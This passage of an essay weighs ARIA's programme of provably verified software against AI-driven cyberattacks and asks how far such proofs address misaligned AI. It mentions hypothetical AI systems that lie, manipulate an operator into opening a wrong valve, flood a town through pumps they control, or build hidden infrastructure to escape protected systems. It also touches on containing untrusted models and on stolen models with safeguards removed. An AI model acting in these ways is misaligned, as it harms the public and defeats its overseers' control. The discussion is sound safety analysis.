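ARIA now justifies the programme by saying it could make society more resilient. AI is making cyberattacks easier, and proofs could protect the software that everyone depends on. In her reply to the critics, Ammann pointed out that an AI that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, while a proof that a whole class of bugs is absent helps only defenders. She hoped that enough verified software could end the contest between them. Attackers can still look for whatever the proofs leave out, as with the program that reveals its code through timing, so verified software will probably make attacks rarer and harder without ending them.

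This case relies on much less of the original argument. Engineers have to specify what their own software should do, which is easier than defining harm. They need an accurate model of a processor, not of a city or a human body. A water company that installs verified software is safer even if nobody else does. The proof holds whether the attacker is a criminal, with or without an AI, or an AI acting on its own.

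For the same reason, it leaves most of the problem of misaligned AI untouched. A verified operating system doesn't change what an AI is trying to do, reveal whether it is lying, or stop it from persuading an operator to open the wrong valve. If a company puts a misaligned AI in charge of its pumps, that AI can flood the town without exploiting a bug. A commenter on Dickson's essay worried about an AI that avoids protected systems and builds its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

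A commenter under Ammann's reply therefore wrote that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda, though it could be part of one. Others replied that a careful developer achieves little if someone steals its model and removes the safeguards, and that AI companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state attacker. Verified software could help prevent such theft. It could also help contain an AI that its own developers don't trust, if someone extends a proof like the one for xv6 to rule out leaks between programs.
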